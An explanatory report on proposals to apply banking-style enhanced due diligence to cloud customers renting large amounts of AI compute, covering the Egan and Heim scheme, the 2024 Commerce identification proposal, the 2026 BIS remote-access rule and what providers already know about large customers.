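# Enhanced due diligence for high-compute cloud customers: what it would require and what it would reveal

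## What enhanced due diligence is and why it was proposed for cloud computing

Enhanced due diligence is a banking term for the deeper, repeated checks that banks make on their riskiest customers. These checks cover who really owns the company, where its money comes from and what it wants the account for. Since 2023, researchers, companies and officials have proposed similar checks for cloud computing, which would look hardest at customers renting very large amounts of AI computing power, or "compute".

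Developers use specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centers, to train AI models and then to run the finished models for users (called inference). Some developers buy chips and build their own data centers, but many rent. A customer connects over the internet, loads its own software and data onto the provider's machines, and pays by the chip-hour. Renting 10,000 chips for 90 days, for example, comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips for an afternoon, but thousands of chips wired closely together are scarcer, and customers normally reserve them in advance through the provider's sales staff.

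The provider in that contract is usually a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the few largest general cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud), which rent out AI chips alongside hundreds of other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. Both are compute providers, meaning they operate the chips that others use. A colocation operator is a borderline case because it rents out space and power to tenants who install their own servers. It may know little about the tenants' computing beyond how much electricity the servers use.

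Government interest in enhanced due diligence starts with export controls. US rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, but for years the rules did not clearly cover renting them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in third countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers. Only the remote-access rule, in force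 since 19 November 2026, addresses such rentals directly.

Two other worries apply to any customer, whether or not it has ties to China. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of compute, so a very large rental may be an early sign that someone is building a system with dangerous abilities. A customer might also use rented chips to do harm directly, such as by running cyberattacks.

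### The ladder of checks in banking

Customer identification is the most basic level of due diligence. Under the US customer identification rule, a bank opening an account must collect at least the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, and verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time.

The middle rung, customer due diligence, has an international definition. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 and whose 40 recommendations member states write into their own law. The relevant text, which the FATF's Caribbean counterpart publishes as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, has four parts. A bank must:

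- identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources;
- identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and take reasonable measures to verify that too, which for a company means understanding its ownership and control structure;
- understand the "purpose and intended nature of the business relationship", and obtain information on it where appropriate;
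- keep watching the relationship, so that transactions stay consistent with what the bank knows of the customer, its business and its risk profile.

Every customer gets all four, but the bank decides how far to take each one according to risk.

Banks apply enhanced due diligence when the risk is high. The FATF describes it mostly through examples in its interpretive note to the same recommendation. Article 18a of the European Union's anti-money-laundering directive requires a very similar list of measures for business involving high-risk countries. Under that article, the bank must obtain additional information on the customer, its beneficial owners and the intended nature of the relationship, as well as the source of the funds, the source of the owners' wealth and the reasons for transactions. Senior management must approve the start or continuation of the relationship, and the bank must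 increase the number and frequency of its controls.

Much of enhanced due diligence is standard due diligence done more thoroughly, with more facts, more corroboration from sources the customer doesn't control, and closer monitoring. Senior approval is different in kind because it takes the decision away from the employee who earns a commission on the account. This matters in any business where a single customer can bring in a very large amount of revenue.

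### From banks to data centers

In May 2023 Microsoft published a white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed that governments license both the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them. It borrowed the idea of "know your customer" (KYC), the common name for customer due diligence, and applied it to both developers and data center operators. Developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centers. In certain sensitive cases, operators would have to know the customers who were accessing the model. Microsoft also raised the idea that operators report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. By autumn it was calling the approach "KY3C", for cloud, customers and content, according to Technology Record's *Issue 30* (2023). The white paper left for later discussion what a provider should ask and who should hold the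 answers.

The first detailed answer came in October 2023, when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim 2023) proposed that the US government require KYC above a threshold of compute. It also suggested combining this with an existing plan for lighter identity checks on all cloud customers, the plan behind the Commerce Department's 2024 customer-identification proposal. The combination would reproduce the tiers used in banking, with comprehensive due diligence at the top. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan 2023), a comment to BIS two months later, explained why rental suits this kind of control. A cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall an exported chip or see what its owner does with it.

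Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements is the template for most later discussion. The provider would record the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form and status, registered address, directors and senior managers, board members, articles of association, and a tax number or other unique identifier. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it would record full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, and a government-issued identification number. Egan and Heim used the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check this information against domestic and foreign government registries. Egan and Heim expected few difficulties here, because companies already keep such papers ready for their banks.

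The proposal devotes a single line to purpose. The customer would give a high-level overview of what the compute is for, and the provider would, where relevant, investigate sublessors, the parties to whom the customer rents out the compute. Much depends on this line, because a company whose papers are in order may be renting for somebody else. Egan and Heim conceded that a provider can collect a statement of purpose much more easily than it can verify one. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

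Monitoring is supposed to catch some of the customers whose use differs from what they declared. The provider would watch for orders that grow beyond what the stated project needs, and for usage that doesn't fit it, such as a customer who promised to run a finished model but whose chip activity looks like training a new one. It would judge this from chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips connect to each other, without reading code or data.

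Providers would also share information with one another, because a customer could otherwise split a large order across several of them, each of which would see only a modest one. This resembles a practice in banking known as structuring. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people with something to hide began splitting larger sums across days and accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes this gap in cloud computing, in which a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over others, or over other countries. But competitors who share customer data may breach US antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists while revealing nothing else.

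The government would define a "high-risk" profile, and the provider would report customers who match it, much as banks file suspicious activity reports. Possible factors include a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List (foreign parties subject to special export restrictions), owners in a country of concern, board members with significant ties to one, managers affiliated with its research institutions, IP addresses or large data flows traced to it, capital of unclear origin, and an order for far more compute than the leading models need. A confirmed match with the Entity List is much stronger evidence of risk than an affiliation with a foreign university, which many researchers have without having done anything wrong.

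Providers would also use the checks to enforce whatever rules exist, such as a ban on above-threshold compute for Entity List companies, and would record each time they granted or denied such compute.

Compared with the banking rules, the list is heavy on company documents, which belong to the lower levels of due diligence, and it has some odd gaps at the higher levels. It includes no senior approval and no set interval for repeating identity checks, and it includes the source of the customer's money only as a risk factor.

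### The expected burden, and what has changed

Egan and Heim cited an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance, which includes KYC, in 2022. They thought the burden in cloud computing was "likely to be low", because they had in mind a threshold around the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models reached that threshold, and the few providers that could serve such customers were among the richest companies in the world. Egan and Heim also expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so providers would seldom face borderline cases. Deals of that size already went through sales teams, who might be doing "something similar to a KYC" to make sure the customer would pay.

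If the provider has already looked into the customer for commercial reasons, the check costs little, but the provider may also learn very little from it. In an extreme case described in Microsoft's white paper, Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 graphics chips, exclusively for OpenAI, so it didn't need a registry search to identify the customer.

This was a reasonable judgment about 2023, and for frontier training it has held up for some time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same argument, that only a few companies can carry out such training runs, and only once or twice a year. But the obligation that arrived in 2026 covers much smaller customers. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, a measure of chips' combined processing power, which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according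 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Many companies that will never build a frontier model rent clusters of that size. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s working at 40 percent of peak speed would need about two years to match outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

The work also falls on more firms than the hyperscalers Egan and Heim had in mind, including firms without a compliance department like Microsoft's, such as a neocloud in Malaysia. BIS now expects chip exporters to obtain and keep records of the customer checks that foreign data centers make, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

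Egan and Heim explicitly left out inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts KYC for training, which deals with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, with KYC for inference, which must handle huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software.

### Three aims that need different facts

Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in the cloud tend to present them as a way to enforce export controls, oversee frontier AI and prevent misuse all at once. These goals require different information, so a check that helps with one can be nearly useless for another.

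To keep restricted parties out, a provider mostly needs to know who the customer is, including its headquarters, its ultimate parent, and whoever is behind the contracting company. The customer's planned use matters only in a few cases, such as the remote-access rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems. Recipients in China must also screen for unauthorized users under a January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register, which requires "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access as a condition of certain licensed chip exports. Where a limit on compute applies, the amount each customer has matters too, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year.

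The leading AI developers are already known, so a government that wants advance warning of frontier AI development needs to know how much compute a customer is using, whether the job is training, and when it starts. Usage records, unlike directors' home addresses, help a lot with this. Software can classify workloads from these records, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers. Checks on customers also miss developers that train in their own data centers, so Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme might eventually cover in-house compute.

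Enhanced due diligence is least suited to detecting misuse, because the evidence is usually in the content of the work, which the provider of a rented cluster normally cannot see. The amount of compute may not help either. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some models with worrying biological or cyber uses do not need massive compute, so their makers would never cross the threshold. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could instead spot unusually heavy inference, as when someone uses AI to search code for vulnerabilities, but finds it uncertain whether such use would stand out. It also doubts that monitoring content at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

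BlueDot Impact, which publishes introductions to AI safety, distinguishes between cloud providers' checks on AI developers and AI companies' checks on the people who use their models. A dangerous chatbot user is typically a customer of the AI company, which is itself the cloud provider's high-compute customer. Full due diligence on the AI company, including all its beneficial owners, would therefore not identify that user.

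## What US rules already require of data centers and cloud providers

No US regulation requires the full set of checks that Egan and Heim proposed. Sanctions law bars American companies from serving the people and businesses on the Treasury's lists, so American providers screen customers' names against those lists however small the rental. The Commerce Department has also tried twice to make companies find out who is renting computing power. Its January 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but it seems never to have become final. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is legally binding, but it works indirectly, through the companies that supply chips to data centers abroad. Most of the detailed commentary on both comes from law firms writing for their clients.

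### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, number 13984, on 19 January 2021. It directed Commerce to make US providers verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts for "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented servers, storage and chips. The concern at the time was that hackers could rent American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's order 14110, of October 2023, extended the plan to foreign resellers of US cloud services. It also required Commerce to collect reports when foreign persons use those services to train large AI models.

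BIS put both orders into a single draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Each US provider would run a written "customer identification program", like a bank's, to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. A company would also have to name its beneficial owners. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* points out that providers would track the identity of every customer but verify only the foreign ones. Providers would still have to question every customer to find out who is foreign, so this limit would reduce only the verification work. A foreign customer who convincingly passed as American would escape verification.

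The proposal would have required providers to certify their identification programs to Commerce every year and to make sure that their foreign resellers ran programs too. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* adds that a provider could have earned an exemption from the identification program by adopting certain security measures. If the government found that a foreign person or country was using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, it could have ordered providers to cut off the customers concerned or put conditions on them. Providers would have had a year to comply, according to Mondaq (2024).

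Most of this is basic identification, and it would have applied equally to a foreigner renting one server for a weekend and one renting 10,000 chips. Only the training reports, the part of the proposal closest to enhanced due diligence, singled out large customers. A provider would have had to report transactions in which a foreign person trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This part was also the least finished, because the proposal didn't settle which models counted. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that Commerce left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. Commerce also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

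Comments on BIS (2024) were due by 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the extension to resellers. He left in place his own order 13984, the original authority for the identification program, so Commerce could still finish that program.

### How the remote-access rule works

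In May 2025 guidance, BIS asked chip exporters to get each data center they supplied to attest in writing that it had the infrastructure to run the servers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. BIS also asked them to look more closely at any site of 10 megawatts or more, because a site that large might supply chips for training models for countries of concern. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the Trump administration was also imposing know-your-customer conditions country by country and case by case. Many of these conditions came from the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the administration had declined to enforce.

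The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes such conditions a general requirement. It adds section 744.24 to BIS's Export Administration Regulations. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the supplier has "knowledge" that the center gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS decides applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

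The TPP of a chip is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review (2026) puts an H100 at 15,832, so a data center crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. With Nvidia's newer B200, it crosses at 334 chips, which fit in five racks of 72. The count covers "linked data centers" as well as single sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count as linked if they share work as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. Two buildings with 400 H100s each would therefore exceed the threshold if a provider ran them as one cluster.

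Before shipping, the supplier must find out whom the data center serves. It must obtain the center's own customer checks and be able to show them to BIS, and those checks must cover whether persons in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. According to National Law Review, BIS included ownership so that companies couldn't avoid the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

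If the answers show restricted-country use above the threshold, the supplier needs a license. Otherwise, it can ship under this section without one, but, as National Law Review describes, it must warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's authorization. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. BIS's general guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, tells exporters to decide whether a transaction shows "red flags". If there are none, an exporter can ordinarily rely on what the customer has told it and has no duty to inquire further. Section 744.24 departs from this normal practice by treating a data center's refusal or inability to provide enough information to verify compliance as a red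 flag in itself. The supplier is then presumed to have "knowledge" unless it resolves the matter before going ahead.

Suppose a neocloud in Japan orders 2,000 chips from a server maker. Its biggest tenant is a company registered in Ireland that rents 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, and won't say who owns it. The neocloud has no evidence that the owner is Chinese, but it can't show that the owner isn't. The server maker must get an answer, apply for a license or give up the sale. If the owner turns out to be a Dutch pension fund, the shipment can go ahead as normal.

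The presumption applies to the seller, but it pressures data centers to check their customers. A foreign provider whose own country has never required such checks must now make them if it wants to keep buying American chips. This pressure should work best on providers that are still growing, because one that already has all the chips it needs faces no questions from suppliers, only the threat of later enforcement.

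Some providers will struggle to comply even if they want to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing offtake contracts, in which a customer commits to buy capacity, may not entitle the provider to the information it now needs to comply. The Irish tenant in the example above may have the right to withhold that information.

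### Changes of use, indirect customers and existing contracts

The license requirement continues after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts renting enough of them to restricted-country companies, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the "transfer" needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

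The rule still applies when a company rents through an intermediary, because it covers indirect access and compute supplied "for" a restricted-country company as well as "to" one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as extending to customers that train or provide models for such companies. On that reading, the rule would cover a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen.

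The rule's boundaries are not entirely clear. The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the customer checks must cover ownership and control more broadly. A French company with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder would normally fall outside the license requirement, though the checks would reveal the shareholding. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted customers more broadly than BIS's summary does, including companies that people in the listed countries own or control. A cautious supplier may well turn such customers away.

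It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each restricted-country company separately or to all of them combined. BIS's background text refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If it applies to the combined total, ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the limit, and the provider would need to know who owns customers far too small to count as high-compute.

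Data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90-day period. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still be reviewing objections when the February deadline arrives.

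Customer checks matter less in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers prone to smuggling. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a license regardless of who the tenants are, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

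### What neither measure covers

Section 744.24 applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this section, while renting 758 in Norway would trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to verify the customer's identity, but it would not have stopped the rental.

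| | 2024 proposal | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Apparently never final | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Who must act | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers, and foreign data centers that change use |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Restricted-country companies, including those served indirectly |
| Size of rental | Any, with extra reports on large AI training | Above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
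| American customer in an American data center | No verification | Outside the rule |

The last row of the table covers American developers that rent from American providers. These developers are among the largest cloud customers in the world, and neither measure would give a government early notice of their training runs.

BIS justifies the remote-access rule by citing what foreign militaries and intelligence services might do with advanced AI, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, spying through computer networks and spreading disinformation. Some of these dangers also come up in arguments about AI safety, but whether the rule applies depends on the customer's nationality, not its project. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to forecast the weather, but not a British start-up that rents 50,000 to train a model with worrying biological abilities, unless the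 start-up is doing so for a restricted-country company.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argues that renting out a computer is none of these, and cites a 2009 BIS advisory opinion to that effect. On this argument, controlling remote access would be a departure from longstanding BIS policy rather than the closing of a "loophole".

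The way BIS framed section 744.24 answers much of this objection. When a supplier ships chips to a data center in Japan, the license requirement applies to the shipment itself, which nobody doubts is an export. Export law has long restricted some shipments based on what the recipient plans to do with the goods.

The argument is harder for BIS to make when a data center already owns the chips and takes on a new tenant, because the chips neither move nor change owners. BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, and a new tenant arguably changes both. But that comes close to treating the rental as the controlled event, contrary to the 2009 opinion.

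BIS's claims about the past are weaker. In October 2023 it issued a rule requiring licenses for chips destined for companies headquartered in a restricted country or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) reminded exporters that this requirement had applied since 17 November 2023, even to such companies' operations abroad. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the guidance let genuine data center operators continue, until further notice, to use chips they already had. The guidance also referred exporters to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

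BIS went further with the November rule and now maintains that the 2023 wording, which covered chips "for an entity" of this kind, already included chips in somebody else's data center if such a company was the main user. National Law Review objects that the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented compute, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. A provider that rented to a Chinese company in 2024 was following BIS's own advice, and it would be harsh to punish it for that. BIS's reading of the 2023 text may take years to reach a judge, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency rules. A company is most likely to challenge that reading when defending itself against a penalty.

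Congress could settle the matter for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items over the internet or through the cloud. Because goods inside the United States are already subject to the export regulations, it would probably give BIS power over the rental in Virginia too. The bill alone would not oblige providers to check anyone, since BIS would still have to write the rules. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Crowell & Moring nevertheless expects compliance to require enhanced due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions.

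The Senate version, S. 3519, is sponsored by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The administration has gone ahead without it. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, so the decision to act without a new statute seems to have come from above BIS.

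### Other countries

No comparable duty to investigate large compute customers appears to be in force or formally proposed in the EU, the UK or Singapore. The EU's AI Act collects one of the same facts, but from developers instead of cloud providers. A developer must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train. China's counter-terrorism law requires telecom and internet companies to do basic identity checks on customers, however much they rent, and to refuse anyone who won't identify themselves. Malaysia, where many of the rentals that worried BIS took place, is planning its own disclosure law.

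## What providers already know about their largest customers

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would make data centers report information that many of them already have. A company can't rent thousands of AI chips for a year anonymously, because the provider's sales staff, lawyers, credit team and engineers all deal with the customer for commercial reasons and keep records.

### From the first sales call to renewal

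A hypothetical Canadian start-up wants 4,000 H100s for a year to train models for drug companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 35 million chip-hours would cost about $70 million. The steps below are ordinary commercial practice, though the details vary by provider.

On the first call, the customer gives the provider a company name, a contact, a rough budget and a description of the project, all unverified. The description is probably more specific than anything the start-up would write on a government form, because the provider needs it to design the cluster. Training one large model takes chips wired closely together, while a finished model can run on machines at several sites. A customer that lies about which of these it plans to do risks paying $70 million for the wrong cluster. Lying about the model's purpose is less risky, because the purpose doesn't affect the wiring.

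The contract adds the start-up's legal name, place of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the name of the person who signs. The provider's lawyers want these details in case they need to sue. They have less reason to care who owns the start-up, unless a parent company is guaranteeing the payments.

The credit team will want accounts, evidence of recent funding and perhaps a deposit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers also exchange information with other companies to reduce credit risk. But a credit team checks whether the customer will pay, while a bank doing enhanced due diligence also checks where the money came from. If the start-up paid the whole $70 million in advance, the credit risk would disappear and the credit team could end its checks, but the payment would prompt a bank to ask who had supplied the cash.

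Standard sanctions screening checks only the names the provider has. If a company on a sanctions list secretly controls a start-up customer, the screening will find no match.

The file also includes the order, which specifies the type and number of chips, the site, the network connections and the start and end dates. The order is the most reliable part of the file, because the provider has to deliver what it describes.

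Once the engineers get involved, the provider learns how the start-up plans to move its data in, what software it uses and how it will recover when machines fail. The provider can also learn from support requests, since a customer whose training job keeps crashing has to describe the job to get help. The support engineers may know more about the project than the compliance staff, but they have no particular reason to share what they know.

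The provider can also see the IP addresses, devices, languages and time zones of the people who log in. If nearly all of the Canadian start-up's users worked Shenzhen office hours, the provider would have reason to ask why. The users could hide their location with a virtual private network, but changing their working hours to avoid suspicion would be more inconvenient.

By the time a customer renews its contract, the provider has a year of invoices, payments from a known bank account and a detailed record of use. It can compare the new order with the old one. But an ordinary renewal doesn't oblige anyone to ask again who owns the company, and a start-up's owners can change a lot in a year.

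### What the provider's systems record

Heim and colleagues sorted the data available to compute providers into five classes. They asked whether providers already collect each class and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, devices | Yes | Yes, much of it |
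| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Measurements inside each machine | Chip activity, use of memory bandwidth | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers typically cannot inspect it, by design |

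The data that best identify a customer are also the easiest to fake, because the customer enters its own name and address. Usage is harder to fake. The provider meters chip-hours itself, and a customer that wants to disguise its power consumption has to change how its software runs, and will probably get less work out of the chips it is paying for.

From billing records alone, a provider can multiply the number of chips by the rental period to estimate the total compute available to a customer, which is the most the customer could have used on any single job with that provider. For the Canadian start-up, 4,000 H100s running at peak speed for a year, at the 16-bit precision common in training, would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, the start-up could pass the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 in about ten weeks. The invoice doesn't show whether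 it did, because the same chips could have been used to train 50 small models or answer chatbot queries all year. Heim and colleagues think the cluster and machine measurements could often show how the chips were used.

Providers cannot tell from invoices or power readings what a model can do or what data it was trained on. That information is in the code and data, which customers pay to keep private. A drug company, for example, would be unlikely to keep unpublished research on a machine that the cloud provider could read.

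The findings on customer information come largely from conversations and from the 2022 to 2024 privacy policies of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack). These policies describe what a provider may collect from customers in general, not what it actually holds on its largest one, and they may have changed since. The technical findings have better support, because Heim and colleagues also interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. According to those interviews, providers often already collect the cluster and machine measurements and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve the service.

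### What the industry told the Commerce Department

A few months after those interviews, companies and trade associations described their knowledge of customers quite differently in comments on the 2024 customer-identification proposal. They all had a reason to play down that knowledge, because the proposal would have made providers report certain AI training that they had "knowledge" of. A provider that claimed to see a lot would have exposed itself to more reporting requirements.

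The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, went furthest, writing that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and so can't know when a customer is training an AI model. It said they would have to rely on the customer to tell them, and most wouldn't have staff who could judge whether the model met the government's technical criteria.

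SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, conceded that a provider can normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but said it cannot normally see what the model can do or how the customer trained it. CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and ten other trade groups argued in a letter that providers "do not readily have access" to facts about customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices.

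The coalition's blanket denial seems to conflict with the interviews, but the two probably describe different businesses. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized. A web host with 50,000 small customers has no reason to study what any one of them is running, but a company that has given 4,000 chips to a single customer has good reason to monitor whether they are working. The coalition may also have used "monitoring workloads" to mean reading the customer's software, which Heim and colleagues agree that providers don't do. SIIA's description is compatible with both accounts, and the two facts it concedes are nearly enough to work out a customer's compute budget.

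The same associations were much more confident about their ability to catch abuse. The joint letter listed requirements for opening accounts, risk analysis based on customers' behavior, and processes to detect and stop suspicious activity. In a separate filing, CCIA (2024) added systems for handling abuse reports and "blackbox monitoring", which in engineering usually means observing a system from outside without examining its internal workings. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a customer that uses rented servers to attack other people sends hostile traffic across the network and prompts complaints from victims, while a customer training a model sends very little traffic out and gives nobody a reason to complain.

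The three largest cloud companies mostly argued about cost and targeting. Amazon Web Services warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft, which had been promoting know-your-customer rules only a year earlier, asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements*). Apparently in an earlier round of comments, on Trump's 2021 order, Microsoft and Google Cloud argued that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*). NetChoice, a trade association that represents Amazon and Google, called the 2024 identity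 checks "overly burdensome, not sufficiently targeted" (The Record).

Although others in the industry were hostile, BSA, another software trade group, thought know-your-customer requirements could play an important role in overseeing AI training if the government targeted them well.

Many of the objections are weaker if the checks apply only to high-compute customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, for instance, cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, compared with Commerce's estimate of $39. Even $500 per review would be ruinous for a web host with thousands of accounts that pay a few dollars a month. For the Canadian start-up's contract, $4,500 is less than a hundredth of one percent of the price. The reviews in the survey also took between 31 and 210 days. A long delay could matter more than the cost to a start-up in a hurry, although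 the review could overlap with the contract negotiations.

### How knowledge varies with the type of sale

Someone who rents a few chips through a website may never speak to an employee of the provider, in which case the provider's file on them consists mainly of an email address, payment details and login records. CCIA pointed out that a criminal can get past identity checks with a stolen identity, someone else's login or a false IP address. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added prepaid cards and internet phone numbers, and noted that attackers quickly abandon infrastructure after using it. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives, concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce such abuse.

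This is a reasonable case against relying on identity checks to stop hackers, but it doesn't carry over to a negotiated contract for thousands of chips. A stolen credit card won't cover a $70 million bill, and the customer can't abandon the account after an hour without losing the computing it wanted. SIIA's warning that customers can hide an account's real owners by dealing through third parties is more troubling. A front company can have genuine registration papers, a real bank account, competent engineers and a perfect payment record. It would pass every commercial check described so far without the provider learning anything about the company behind it.

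Hyperscalers and neoclouds probably know their large customers in different ways. A start-up may have used a hyperscaler's storage and office software for years before ordering AI chips, so the hyperscaler may have years of records on it, though these may be scattered among departments that rarely talk to each other. A neocloud may have met the customer only recently, but it has fewer customers and depends on them more. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus. But the customer's name and the revenue don't show whose work was running on the chips, because Microsoft sells computing to its own customers.

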